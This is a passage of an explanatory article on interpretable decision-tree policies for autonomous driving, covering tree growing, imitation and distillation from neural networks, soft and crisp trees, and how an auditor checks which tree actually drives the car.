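# Explaining decision trees used in autonomous driving: from single decisions to the whole tree

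## Decision trees as driving policies

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. Each test compares one quantity with a fixed value, and the result determines either the next test or the final decision. In an autonomous car, a decision tree can serve as the driving policy, the rule that maps what the car measures at a given moment to an action, such as braking or changing lanes.

Researchers study tree policies mainly because people can read them. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising such trees, says that a person can follow a small tree's path to a decision by hand and understand each test as a rule by itself. Neither is possible with a neural network with tens of thousands of weights, and a tree loses both properties as it grows.

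The policy is one part of the car's software. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide the work into perception, localisation, planning and control. A tree policy usually belongs to planning. Perception software turns camera, radar and lidar signals into distances and speeds, the tree uses those numbers to choose an action, and control software works the pedals and steering. If the perception software measures a 25 m gap as 35 m, the tree chooses an action for a 35 m gap.

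### The example tree

An invented highway example, small enough to check by hand, shows the parts of a decision tree. It uses three features, which are measured or computed inputs: the gap to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed at which that gap shrinks, and the free gap in the left lane.

Each test in the tree is called a split. Split 1 tests whether the gap ahead is under 30 m. If it is, split 2 tests whether the closing speed is over 5 m/s. If that is also true, the action is BRAKE; otherwise, split 3 tests whether the left-lane gap is over 25 m and leads to CHANGE LEFT or KEEP SPEED. If the gap ahead is 30 m or more, split 4 tests whether the closing speed is over 8 m/s and leads to BRAKE or KEEP SPEED. The five end points are called leaves. The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 logged driving states reach each leaf.

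| Leaf | Gap ahead | Closing speed | Left-lane gap | Action | Logged states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 30 m | over 5 m/s | any | BRAKE | 100 |
| 2 | under 30 m | 5 m/s or less | over 25 m | CHANGE LEFT | 150 |
| 3 | under 30 m | 5 m/s or less | 25 m or less | KEEP SPEED | 150 |
| 4 | 30 m or more | over 8 m/s | any | BRAKE | 50 |
| 5 | 30 m or more | 8 m/s or less | any | KEEP SPEED | 550 |

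Each row describes a region, the set of all inputs that reach one leaf. With three features, a region is a box in three-dimensional space. The boxes do not overlap and together cover the whole space, so every combination of values has exactly one action. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) describes any policy that depends only on the current input as a partition of the input space with an action attached to each part. A large box can have a low count. Leaf 4 covers every gap from 30 m upwards, but only 50 logged states fall into it, because cars in the log rarely closed that fast.

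Three states will serve as test cases, each written as gap ahead, closing speed and left-lane gap:

- State A is 20 m, 9 m/s, 40 m. The gap is under 30 m and the closing speed over 5 m/s, so the car brakes at leaf 1.
- State B is 20 m, 6 m/s, 40 m. It passes the same two tests with the same outcomes and also ends at leaf 1.
- State C is 29 m, 5 m/s, 10 m. A closing speed of exactly 5 m/s is not over 5 m/s, and the left lane has too little room, so the car keeps its speed at leaf 3.

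### Growing a tree from data

An engineer can write such a tree by hand, but more often an algorithm grows it from recorded examples, each pairing feature values with a correct answer. The standard algorithm is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It starts with all the examples at the top, tries many combinations of feature and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the answers, and repeats this in each branch. The search is greedy, meaning that CART never revises an earlier test, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size.

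Choosing the test that best separates the examples requires a measure of separation. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021), which grows trees to predict where other drivers are heading, uses information gain, the drop in uncertainty that a test brings. The uncertainty of a group is its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of examples with answer $i$. Entropy is zero when every example in the group has the same answer.

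Suppose each of the 1,000 logged states in the example is labeled with the action a skilled driver took, and these actions agree with the tree. The full log has 700 cases of KEEP SPEED, 150 of BRAKE and 150 of CHANGE LEFT, an entropy of 1.18 bits. Split 1 sends 400 states to the near branch (100 BRAKE, 150 CHANGE LEFT, 150 KEEP SPEED; 1.56 bits) and 600 to the other (50 BRAKE, 550 KEEP SPEED; 0.41 bits). The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.87 bits, so the gain is 0.31. The near branch is more mixed than the full log, but split 2 then separates out all 100 BRAKE cases and leaves 300 states divided evenly between two actions, a gain of 0.81 bits. At each split, CART would compute the gain for every candidate test and keep the test with the highest.

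Real logs contain noise, and a tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit that noise. Brewitt and colleagues therefore limited the depth to seven tests and applied cost-complexity pruning, which removes branches that improve accuracy too little to justify their size.

### The closed loop

A tree that drives is harder to grow than one that sorts photographs because, unlike the answer given for a photograph, each action affects the tree's later inputs. Suppose the gap ahead is 40 m, the closing speed is 7 m/s and both vehicles hold their speed. The example tree reaches leaf 5, KEEP SPEED. One second later the gap is 33 m and the action is the same. After another second the gap is 26 m, the answer at split 1 is now yes, and the car brakes at leaf 1. Keeping speed led to the state in which the policy brakes. This cycle of action, changed traffic situation and new action is called the closed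 loop.

*SPOT* points out that training a tree policy takes more than a fixed set of examples, because a choice in one state alters how often the car meets other states. Finding the best tree under these conditions is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *TreeIRL*, a paper from the self-driving company Motional, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the typical failure of policies that only copy recorded drivers: small deviations add up until the car is in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

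*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of training data can affect a tree's performance. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the researchers first used CART to grow a tree from a neural network's recorded decisions. This tree had 256 leaves and scored −359, while the network scored 478. They then trained a tree with DAgger, in which the learner drives, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. This tree scored 395 with only 16 leaves. Since both trees learned from the same network, the results suggest that a log of good driving, however long, can be a poor basis for a tree.

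The same problem affects testing. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that comparisons with logged trajectories take few resources to run and are easy to reproduce, but often don't show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes.

### Other structures called trees

Engineers use the word "tree" for at least two other things in a driving system, and the methods for explaining a decision tree do not apply to them without changes.

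A behaviour tree also switches a robot between actions, but its nodes return a status, whereas the leaf of a decision tree returns nothing. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, explain how it runs. The top node sends out a signal, called a tick, at a fixed frequency. Inner nodes pass the tick on to their children, and each node that receives it returns Success, Failure or Running. Sequence and Fallback nodes both work through their children from left to right and stop at the first that is still running. A Sequence node also stops if a child fails, and a Fallback node if a child succeeds.

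Colledanchise and Ögren show that any decision tree can be converted into a behaviour tree, and the conversion shows how the two differ. Split 3 of the example tree becomes a Fallback node. Its left child is a Sequence of the test "left-lane gap over 25 m" and the action CHANGE LEFT, and its right child is the action KEEP SPEED. For the two trees to behave alike, the actions must always return Running. If CHANGE LEFT could return Failure, the Fallback node would move on to KEEP SPEED, and the car would take the action of leaf 3 in a state that belongs to leaf 2. An auditor of a behaviour tree therefore needs the return values as well as the measurements. Some behaviour trees also contain nodes with memory, and in those trees the current input alone does not determine the action.

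Some vehicle engineers use behaviour trees. The developers of iQmatic, a project led by the truck maker Scania to build an autonomous heavy truck, chose them because they are readable and easy to maintain. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) follows a team at an automotive company through three months of adopting them for the first time. Alternatives include finite state machines, which switch between named modes, and arbitration graphs, in which nested selectors choose among options by priority or cost. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) describes all three as structures for the layer that picks manoeuvres.

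The term "decision tree" is also used for a search tree, whose nodes are possible future situations and whose edges are the actions that lead from one to the next. Motional's TreeIRL uses Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the present situation, extends the tree step by step, estimates how each branch would turn out and explores the promising ones more. The search produces a set of candidate trajectories, and a neural network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one. Motional tested the planner on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas.

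Other planners build their trees differently. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the branches represent possible reactions of other drivers, and branching stops after the first few steps because the tree would otherwise grow exponentially. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) builds and prunes a tree of trajectories at a fixed frequency, and immediately executes a safe fallback if no feasible trajectory remains.

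The planner builds a new search tree of this kind in each planning cycle, so nobody can inspect the tree before the drive. Explaining the planner's choice requires the predicted futures and their scores, and in TreeIRL a neural network produces those scores.

Systems described as decision trees sometimes contain no tree. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe building and correcting a "decision tree" for intersections. Their "tree" is a formula, with no splits or leaves, that gives each of five manoeuvres a probability based on a weighted sum of its attributes. A language model then revises the choice.

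### Decision trees in driving research

Genuine decision trees appear in three roles, of which choosing manoeuvres is the closest to the example tree. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write trees as Python code for highway-env, a simple highway simulator. Once a second, the tree picks one of five actions: hold speed and lane, slow down, speed up, move left or move right. When a car crashes, the language model reviews the collision and revises the code. Across three levels of traffic, the trees drove for an average of 25.15, 16.75 and 13.55 seconds before a hazard or the time limit ended the run. A neural network trained by trial and error lasted 10.90, 8.60 and 5.50 seconds. The network was a modest baseline, with two layers and 90,000 training steps, and both sets of times are short for highway driving.

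The size of these trees matters as much as their scores. In a separate set of experiments, the tree for the lightest traffic had 49 nodes and a depth of 10, while the tree for the densest traffic had 65 nodes and a depth of 34. Tracing the longest path in the deeper tree by hand means following 34 tests, which is possible but which most people would find difficult.

Paleja and colleagues used trees to control speed and steering directly. Because acceleration and steering angle are continuous, each leaf holds a short formula, such as a weighted sum of two features, instead of a fixed action. Related work trains soft trees, which blend their branches by weights. In a simulated multi-lane ring road, a tree with 16 leaves and 269 adjustable numbers scored 1,281, while a network with 83,458 scored 1,012, though the network's results varied widely between runs. A smaller network with 3,266 adjustable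 numbers scored 1,240, so the tree's lead over a well-chosen network was slight. In lane keeping, the largest network did better than the trees with such short formulas. The team also demonstrated its approach with 14 small robot cars.

The third role is prediction, in which the tree does not control anything. Brewitt and colleagues' GRIT estimates whether another vehicle will turn or go straight from features such as its speed, its angle in the lane and whether it is in the correct lane for a given exit. GRIT has a separate tree for each combination of exit and type of turn, 47 in total over four recorded junctions and roundabouts. It was about as accurate as a neural network at two of the sites and slightly less accurate at the other two.

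### Trees and neural networks in commercial cars

Commercial developers have instead moved towards neural networks. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe two decades in which engineers built cars from separate modules with hand-tuned rules, then a decisive shift in 2024 and 2025 to end-to-end networks, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. Their clearest case is Tesla, which released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code with a single neural network. NVIDIA and Rivian have published similar plans, and carmakers including Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have formed partnerships with them. Zeng and colleagues, who favour trees, also call neural networks the dominant approach.

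Hand-written driving rules are nested if-then clauses, which makes them the closest thing to a decision tree in commercial driving systems. Tesla's removal of such rules is therefore also evidence about decision trees, even if nobody at Tesla called them that.

The evidence is incomplete because Nebot and Berrio Perez trace a trend without counting systems, and companies seldom publish their planning code. A small tree inside a commercial car could easily go unnoticed. Neural networks have not displaced every rule either. Tomov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that learned planners "have struggled to live up to their promise". They report that the safety driver had to take over several times on the road from DriveIRL, an earlier learned planner, and that a rule-based filter that discards dangerous trajectories made it substantially safer. On present evidence, decision trees drive by themselves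 only in simulators and small robots. An auditor is more likely to find a tree used alongside a neural network, or one trained to imitate a network, which is called distillation.

### Three questions about a tree

A request to "explain the tree" can mean different things. Someone investigating an incident wants to know why the car took one particular action. In state A, it took that action because the gap was under 30 m and the closing speed was over 5 m/s. The 40 m of free space on the left did not affect the decision, because no test on that path uses it. State B has the same explanation, although the car was closing 3 m/s more slowly. GRIT yields the same kind of explanation for its predictions. In one case, the estimated likelihood that a vehicle would go straight was 0.291, because being in the correct lane raised it (weight 1.97) and pointing to the left lowered it (weight 0.30).

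A developer or regulator may instead ask what the policy does in every state. Answering that requires all five rows of the table. Together, the rows show facts that no single decision can, such as that the example tree never changes lane when the gap ahead is 30 m or more. Paleja and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are insufficient in driving because they may not hold in other states.

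A program can check larger trees. Brewitt and colleagues translated their trees into logic and used a solver, which either proves a statement for all inputs or finds a counterexample. For one junction, the solver proved that the trees always assign a vehicle in the lane for going straight a probability above 0.2 of going straight. It refuted the stronger claim that going straight is always the most likely outcome, with a counterexample of a vehicle in that lane, angled to the left and 78 m from its goal.

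Even a complete answer to the other two questions does not show whether the behaviour is safe. In state A, if the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the brakes act at once, the car must decelerate at 2.0 m/s² or more to avoid a collision (9² divided by twice 20). In state B, 0.9 m/s² is enough. The tree contains neither number, because leaf 1 contains only the word BRAKE. How hard the car then slows depends on the control software, the tyres and the road. In state C, the explanation of KEEP SPEED is short and entirely correct, but the gap ahead shrinks by five metres every second.

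## Establishing which tree controls the car

The tree in front of the auditor may not be the policy that drives the car, though all three questions are based on the assumption that it is. A neural network may be driving, with the tree as a distilled copy, or a soft tree may be driving, with a crisp version for people to read. The five-leaf example tree would look the same on paper in every case.

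In state A, the explanation for braking is that the gap was under 30 m and the closing speed was over 5 m/s. If the example tree controls the car, this is exactly how the policy arrived at BRAKE. If a neural network controls the car, the explanation is a guess, because the network contains no 30 m threshold and may have braked for a reason involving the left lane. If a soft tree controls the car, the threshold is real but takes effect gradually, and other leaves also contributed to the action.

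Knowing how a tree was trained isn't enough to tell whether it controls the car. A developer can distil a network into a tree, then delete the network and install the tree. Because the network no longer drives, explanations of the tree are exact even if it is a poor copy. But a poor copy may drive badly, so the training method still matters for safety.

### From network to tree

The simplest form of distillation is plain imitation, in which CART grows a tree from the network's recorded decisions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how far the tree's mistakes can add up. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the tree's actions that are wrong in the states the network visits, and $T$ the number of steps in a drive. If each step costs at most 1, the tree's extra cost over the drive can reach $T^2\epsilon$,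 because one early mistake can take the car into states missing from the records, where the tree may go wrong at every remaining step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

DAgger, the method used to train the better of the two lane-keeping trees described earlier, adds the missing states by letting the tree drive and recording what the network would have done. The developer repeats this in rounds, growing a new tree from all the records so far after each round, and at the end keeps the tree that performs best in validation. In the early rounds the network can drive part of the time, because the first trees make mistakes that lead to states no later tree will visit. Ross and colleagues, who proposed DAgger, tested it on steering a car in a racing game, among other tasks, and it outperformed earlier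 approaches.

DAgger lowers the bound on the extra cost to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. When the network can recover from any mistake, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. On a road, some mistakes end in a collision, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears. The guarantee also requires a learner with a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the support for using DAgger with trees comes from experiments.

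Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed the costly mistakes directly. Their method, VIPER, follows the steps of DAgger but changes how often CART sees each state. It uses the network's Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network's policy from then on. With $V(s)$ as the value of following the network from the start, each state receives the weight

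$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

VIPER weights each state by the loss from taking the worst action there. Suppose the network's own action on an empty road is worth 90 and the worst action 88, while close behind a slow lorry the values are 60 and −40. The weights are then 2 and 100. Before growing each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the records in proportion to these weights, so the state behind the lorry appears 50 times as often as the one on the empty road. If the network has no Q-function to supply the action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weights then reflect how strongly the network prefers some actions over others, which is not the same as how dangerous the others are.

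In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is because VIPER prioritises accuracy in critical states. The advantage may not extend to trees small enough for a person to read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a simpler form of distillation did about as well as VIPER when the trees were small. VIPER's trees also get large on harder tasks. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

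### What 99% agreement can hide

The usual measure of a copy is fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_{\text{tree}}(s_i) = \pi_{\text{net}}(s_i)\right]$$

$\pi_{\text{tree}}$ and $\pi_{\text{net}}$ are the two policies, $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the test states, and the bracket is 1 when the actions match and 0 when they differ. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the auditor needs a tolerance or an average difference, since two angles are rarely identical.

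The formula gives every state the same weight, so common states dominate the result. Suppose a network drives the car and the example tree is its copy. They agree in 990 of the 1,000 logged states, a fidelity of 99%. The other ten states are all in leaf 4, where the gap is 30 m or more, and all ten have a closing speed above 15 m/s. In these states the tree outputs "brake", but the network, which was trained on few such states, keeps the car at its current speed. Fidelity within leaf 4 is 80%, and an auditor who reads the tree will wrongly believe that the car brakes in these ten states.

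One of the ten states might have a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s. If the car brakes at once, it must decelerate at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision (20² divided by twice 40). If the network keeps the car's speed constant for one second first, the gap shrinks to 20 m and the car must decelerate at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which a copy's agreement with the original policy is a very poor guide to its performance. The states lie in a row, and the original policy moves left, then turns off just before the end of the row to collect the full reward. A copy that always moves left differs only at the turn-off, so in a version with 99 steps its fidelity is 99.0%, but it earns nothing. Another copy always moves right and disagrees with the original in nearly every state it passes through, but it reaches a different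 goal whose reward is almost as large. The example is artificial, but a car that follows the motorway correctly and misses its exit has the same problem.

Fidelity also depends on which system was driving when the test states were collected. High fidelity on states from the network's drives shows that the tree describes what the network usually does. It shows little about states that only the tree would reach, which matter if the tree is to take over the driving.

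Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, separately measured how closely a tree agreed with the policy it copied and how well the tree drove. In their traffic simulator, 11 vehicles follow a track with junctions, and the policy picks one of five levels of acceleration. They copied two hand-written policies into trees. One was itself a tree with 39 leaves. The other included a feedback controller that no finite tree can reproduce exactly, and its copies' agreement levelled off at about 97.5%.

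Copies that agreed more with the original generally drove longer between failures, meaning collisions or traffic jams. But moderately pruned trees failed less often than the largest ones, possibly because they changed acceleration less often. Trees drove badly when their training data lacked any information about junctions or came only from the smallest track. An auditor should therefore ask for the feature list and where the training data was collected, as well as the fidelity figure.

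A tree extracted from a network can also have faults that the network lacks. In a toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which the extracted tree missed the ball but the original network did not. If the network had stayed in control, someone auditing the tree would have reported a fault that the deployed policy did not have.

### Soft trees and their crisp versions

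A soft tree needs no network to copy. Each split computes a weight between 0 and 1 for its "yes" branch:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w^\top x - b)}}$$

The vector $x$ holds the features, $w$ holds one weight per feature, $b$ plays the part of a threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply $y$ rises from 0 to 1. The "no" branch gets $1 - y$. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, write the output of a tree with four leaves as a sum over all of them:

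$$y_1y_2\,p_1 + y_1(1-y_2)\,p_2 + (1-y_1)y_3\,p_3 + (1-y_1)(1-y_3)\,p_4$$

where $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the values in the leaves. Small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, so the developer can train the tree by gradients, as with a network. But the action no longer comes from a single leaf.

State C shows the difference. Suppose the example tree is soft with a steepness of 1, BRAKE means a deceleration of 4 m/s², and the other actions leave the speed unchanged. The gap of 29 m is just under the threshold, so split 1 sends 73% of the weight to the near branch and 27% to the other. The closing speed of 5 m/s is exactly on the threshold of split 2, so split 2 sends half of the 73% to BRAKE. Leaf 4 adds a small share, which brings the weight on the two BRAKE leaves to 38%, and the car slows at 1.5 m/s². The crisp tree has the same thresholds but sends state C to leaf 3, where the car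 doesn't slow.

Real conversions lose more than this, because each split of a soft tree usually gives weight to every feature. To make the tree crisp, earlier methods kept only the feature with the largest weight and replaced the gradual transition with a hard one. Both steps change the policy, and the tree isn't trained further to correct the result. The choice of feature can also depend on units, because a gap measured in kilometres needs a weight 1,000 times larger than the same gap in metres to have the same effect.

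### Interpretable Continuous Control Trees

Paleja and colleagues designed Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) to avoid a conversion at the end of training. An ICCT stores the same weights as a soft tree, but at every training step it becomes crisp before it chooses an action, so the reward always results from the crisp tree's actions.

Their example of a split has two features, with values 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, a threshold term of 1 and a steepness of 1. As a soft split it would compute 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 6, giving the "yes" branch a weight of 0.998. The ICCT instead makes two reductions:

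1. It keeps the feature with the largest weight, here the first, and sets the other weight to zero. The sum becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the "yes" branch gets 0.95.
2. It rounds the pair 0.95 and 0.05 to 1 and 0, so the input follows the "yes" branch only.

The finished split tests whether the first feature is over 0.5. With feature values of 2 and 3, the reductions don't change the branch. With values of 0 and 3, the soft split computes 2 and favours "yes", while the reduced split computes −1 and takes "no". If the tree were made crisp only after training, training would have had no chance to correct this reversal. In an ICCT, the reversal affects the reward during training, so training can adjust the weights.

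Hard choices normally make training by gradients impossible, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the chosen branch. ICCTs avoid this problem with the straight-through trick. The tree uses the hard choice to compute an action, but the training algorithm uses the slope of the soft version to compute how to change the weights. In the example, the soft version gives the two features shares of 0.73 and 0.27, so training still adjusts the second feature's weight, and that feature may later replace the first.

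The formulas in the leaves are called linear controllers. The developer fixes the number of features in advance, and training selects them by the same method. In a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. The trace through such a tree identifies a formula, so the auditor also needs the feature values to work out the action.

The lane-keeping task tests the whole design. The policy receives 12 measurements and sets the steering angle on a curving road. In each row of the table, the listed model controlled the car, and each score is an average over five training runs.

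| Model | Leaves | Adjustable numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree, plain imitation | 256 | 766 | −359.0 |
| Distilled tree, DAgger | 16 | 46 | 395.2 |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 16 | 61 | 374.2 |
| ICCT, two features per leaf | 16 | 125 | 458.5 |
| ICCT, all features in every leaf | 16 | 253 | 476.6 |
| Soft tree | 16 | 226 | 464.7 |
| Crisp version of the soft tree | 16 | 61 | −43,526 |
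| Small network | none | 127 | 474.7 |
| Largest network | none | 69,377 | 478.2 |

The soft tree drove nearly as well as the largest network, but its crisp version failed completely. If the car ran the soft tree and the auditor had the crisp version, the auditor would be trying to explain the car's driving by studying a policy that cannot stay in its lane. The size of the failure varied widely between runs, but converting the soft tree to a crisp one also lowered the score in each of the other five tasks.

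The ICCT with two features per leaf came within 20 points of the largest network. Its advantage is that a person can read it, not that it is small, since a network with 127 adjustable numbers did slightly better. Much of its success in this task comes from the formulas in its leaves, because with constant leaves it was no better than the DAgger tree.

### Newer trees that need no conversion

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) applies the straight-through trick to ordinary trees, with one feature per split and no formulas in the leaves. Its method, SYMPOL, works with standard reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. A neural network estimates future rewards during training, but only the tree chooses actions. Changing a split near the top can send many states down a different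 path, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL therefore gradually increases the number of driving steps it collects between updates, up to 128 times the initial number.

Marton and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost between the trained model and the tree that people read. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Values above 0.8 count as large. Cohen's d was 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees, 3.1 for crisp versions of soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. After losses as large as the first two, they write, "we cannot ensure that we are actually interpreting the policy".

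A policy that can be explained exactly can still perform poorly. In the spacecraft task, where a score of 200 counts as a successful landing, SYMPOL's trees averaged −57. The distilled trees did worse, at −150 and −197, while the network scored 241. SYMPOL came closer to the network in simpler control tasks, but none of the tests involved traffic.

Hirota, Sane and Paleja (October 2026) combine distillation with direct training in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*. They distil a network into a tree with formulas in its leaves, turn it into an ICCT and train it further with reinforcement learning. During this second stage, an algorithm splits leaves that limit performance and removes leaves the policy rarely reaches. In a harder version of the spacecraft task with wind and noise, the distilled tree scored 125.1 before the second stage and 258.7 after it, close to the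 original network's 269.6.

In lane keeping, the second stage of training made little difference. The plain distilled tree scored 191.3, the tree with further training 195.4 and the network 191.4. These scores are on a different scale from the 2022 scores, but they suggest that plain imitation does not always perform as poorly as the −359.0 in the table implies. The distilled tree had only 28 adjustable numbers, enough for one split and two formulas, but each formula uses all 12 measurements and is not easy to read.

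A tree that continues to learn after it is distilled from a network is no longer a copy of that network, so fidelity to the network is no longer a useful measure. A printout of the tree made before this further training shows a policy that the car never used.

Hirota and colleagues also trained trees that output a plan of ten actions at each step, so the auditor needs to know how the car uses the plan. In one version, the car carries out the first action and only displays the other nine as a forecast, so a trace fully explains the action. In the other, the car takes a weighted average of the actions that the last ten plans proposed for the present moment. With the weights they used, the newest plan contributes only about 26% of the action, so a correct trace of the current state leaves out almost three quarters of what determined it.

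### Exact tree equivalents of networks

Distillation is approximate, but some networks can be converted into an exactly equivalent tree. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin et al., 2023) describes an algorithm that converts networks that choose from a fixed list of actions and use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Each unit has only two modes, so the algorithm uses a split to determine which mode applies. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network's outputs are linear formulas, and further splits determine which output is the largest.

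In their smallest example, the network has two inputs, a single ReLU unit and three possible actions. The unit switches at zero, so the first split tests whether the second input is above 0. If it isn't, the network always takes action 1. If it is, another split tests whether that input is above 0.001, which leads to action 3 or action 1. The resulting tree has three leaves. The researchers prove that trees built this way match the network for every input.

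Chang and colleagues call these soft decision trees, but each input follows exactly one path, so they are crisp in the sense used here. They propose leaving the network in control and using the tree for verification. In one of their two benchmarks, verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree.

A tree with 100% fidelity on all inputs avoids the main objection to explaining a network through a tree, but it may be unreadable. Each split can compare a weighted sum of all inputs with a threshold, so a trace may consist of many such comparisons. The tree may also be too large to read. The algorithm leaves out branches that no input can reach, and it converted every test network in under 60 seconds, but those networks had only two or four inputs. In the researchers' upper bound on tree size, the width of the largest hidden layer is raised to the number of inputs times the number of layers,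 which is 48 for a lane-keeping network with 12 inputs and four layers.

### Checks on the deployed model

An auditor can first check whether the car loads the same tree file that was used for the explanation by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. The auditor should then follow the software from the perception output to the brake and steering commands and note every model in between. A tree that only produces messages for a display does not control the car. A rule-based filter after the tree, like the one in DriveIRL, can replace the tree's action, so the log should contain both the tree's choice and the final command.

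The code also shows what sort of tree it is. Sigmoid weights at the splits and an output that combines several leaves indicate a soft tree. The auditor should check whether the car averages actions over time or adds randomness. ICCTs sample actions randomly around the value of the leaf's formula during training and use the value itself afterwards, but a developer could leave the training setting on by mistake.

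Replaying a log is a stricter test than measuring fidelity. If the example tree controls the car, it must reproduce the policy's output in all 1,000 logged states, apart from rounding. A single unexplained mismatch shows that something else contributed to the action.

A perfect match is weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent states produce no mismatch, the true rate of disagreement in similar states is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that allows up to about 108 mismatches an hour. Consecutive states in a log resemble each other, so they aren't independent and the real limit is higher.

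Artificial inputs can test what the log does not cover. The auditor feeds them to the deployed software at the point where perception hands over its measurements:

- With a closing speed of 6 m/s, the example tree must brake at a gap of 29.9 m and keep its speed at 30.1 m. A network will probably switch somewhere else, and a soft tree that controls deceleration will change it gradually.
- In state A, the car must still brake when the left-lane gap falls from 40 m to 5 m, because no test on that path uses the left lane. If the action changes, the example tree is not the policy, or not all of it.

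Each split needs a pair of inputs like the first, and each leaf needs a test like the second for every feature its path does not use.

If a network or a soft tree controls the car, the tree can still serve as a summary, provided the developer labels it as one. The auditor should ask for its fidelity by leaf and by action, with counts, on states collected while the deployed policy drove. For the network in the earlier example, the auditor would see that the tree matched it in 40 of 50 states in leaf 4, rather than seeing only the overall figure of 99%. The developer should also give the auditor each of the ten mismatches, with the action the car took.

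Software updates require repeating these checks, because a retrained tree can keep the same five leaves and actions while a threshold changes from 30 m to 26 m.

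## Tracing a single decision

Once the auditor knows that the example tree controls the car, finding out why the car took a particular action is mechanical. The trace lists the tests, and their outcomes, on the path from the top of the tree to that action. A short trace is easy to read, but a long one often tests the same feature several times, so a program can merge those tests into one range per feature.

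Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, gives a procedure of ten lines. Slightly adapted, it runs as follows:

1. Give every feature a lower bound of −∞ and an upper bound of +∞.
2. At each split, compare the feature with the threshold. If the value is below it, reduce the feature's upper bound to the threshold, unless the bound is already lower. If the value is above it, raise the lower bound to the threshold, unless the bound is already higher.
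3. Follow the matching branch and repeat until the path reaches a leaf.
4. Return the leaf's action and all the bounds.

Suzuki's version always overwrites the old bound, without checking which bound is tighter. This is safe for trees grown by CART, which always places a new threshold between values that reached the split, so the new bound is tighter. A hand-written tree might test for a gap under 30 m and later, redundantly, for a gap under 50 m. Overwriting would then loosen the bound from 30 m to 50 m.

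State A has a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 9 m/s and a left-lane gap of 40 m. Split 1 sets the upper bound of the gap to 30 m, and split 2 sets the lower bound of the closing speed to 5 m/s. The path ends at leaf 1, so the output is BRAKE with these two bounds and none on the left-lane gap. State B, which differs only in its closing speed of 6 m/s, produces the same output, as does every other state within these bounds.

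Neither path tests a feature twice, so there was nothing to merge. Suppose the developer replaced leaf 1 with a split that makes the car brake harder if the gap is under 12 m. State A would pass the 30 m test and fail the 12 m test, so the merged range would be 12 m to 30 m. Each feature ends up with at most two bounds, however long the path is. If the 34-test path in the highway tree written by a language model used eight numerical features, merging would leave at most 16 bounds.

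The program should also record whether a range includes its end point. State C is at exactly 5 m/s, so without this record the bounds would not show which side of split 2 it falls on.

### What the log must hold

The car doesn't have to store traces, because an investigator can recompute them from the tree and its inputs. This works only if the log is complete:

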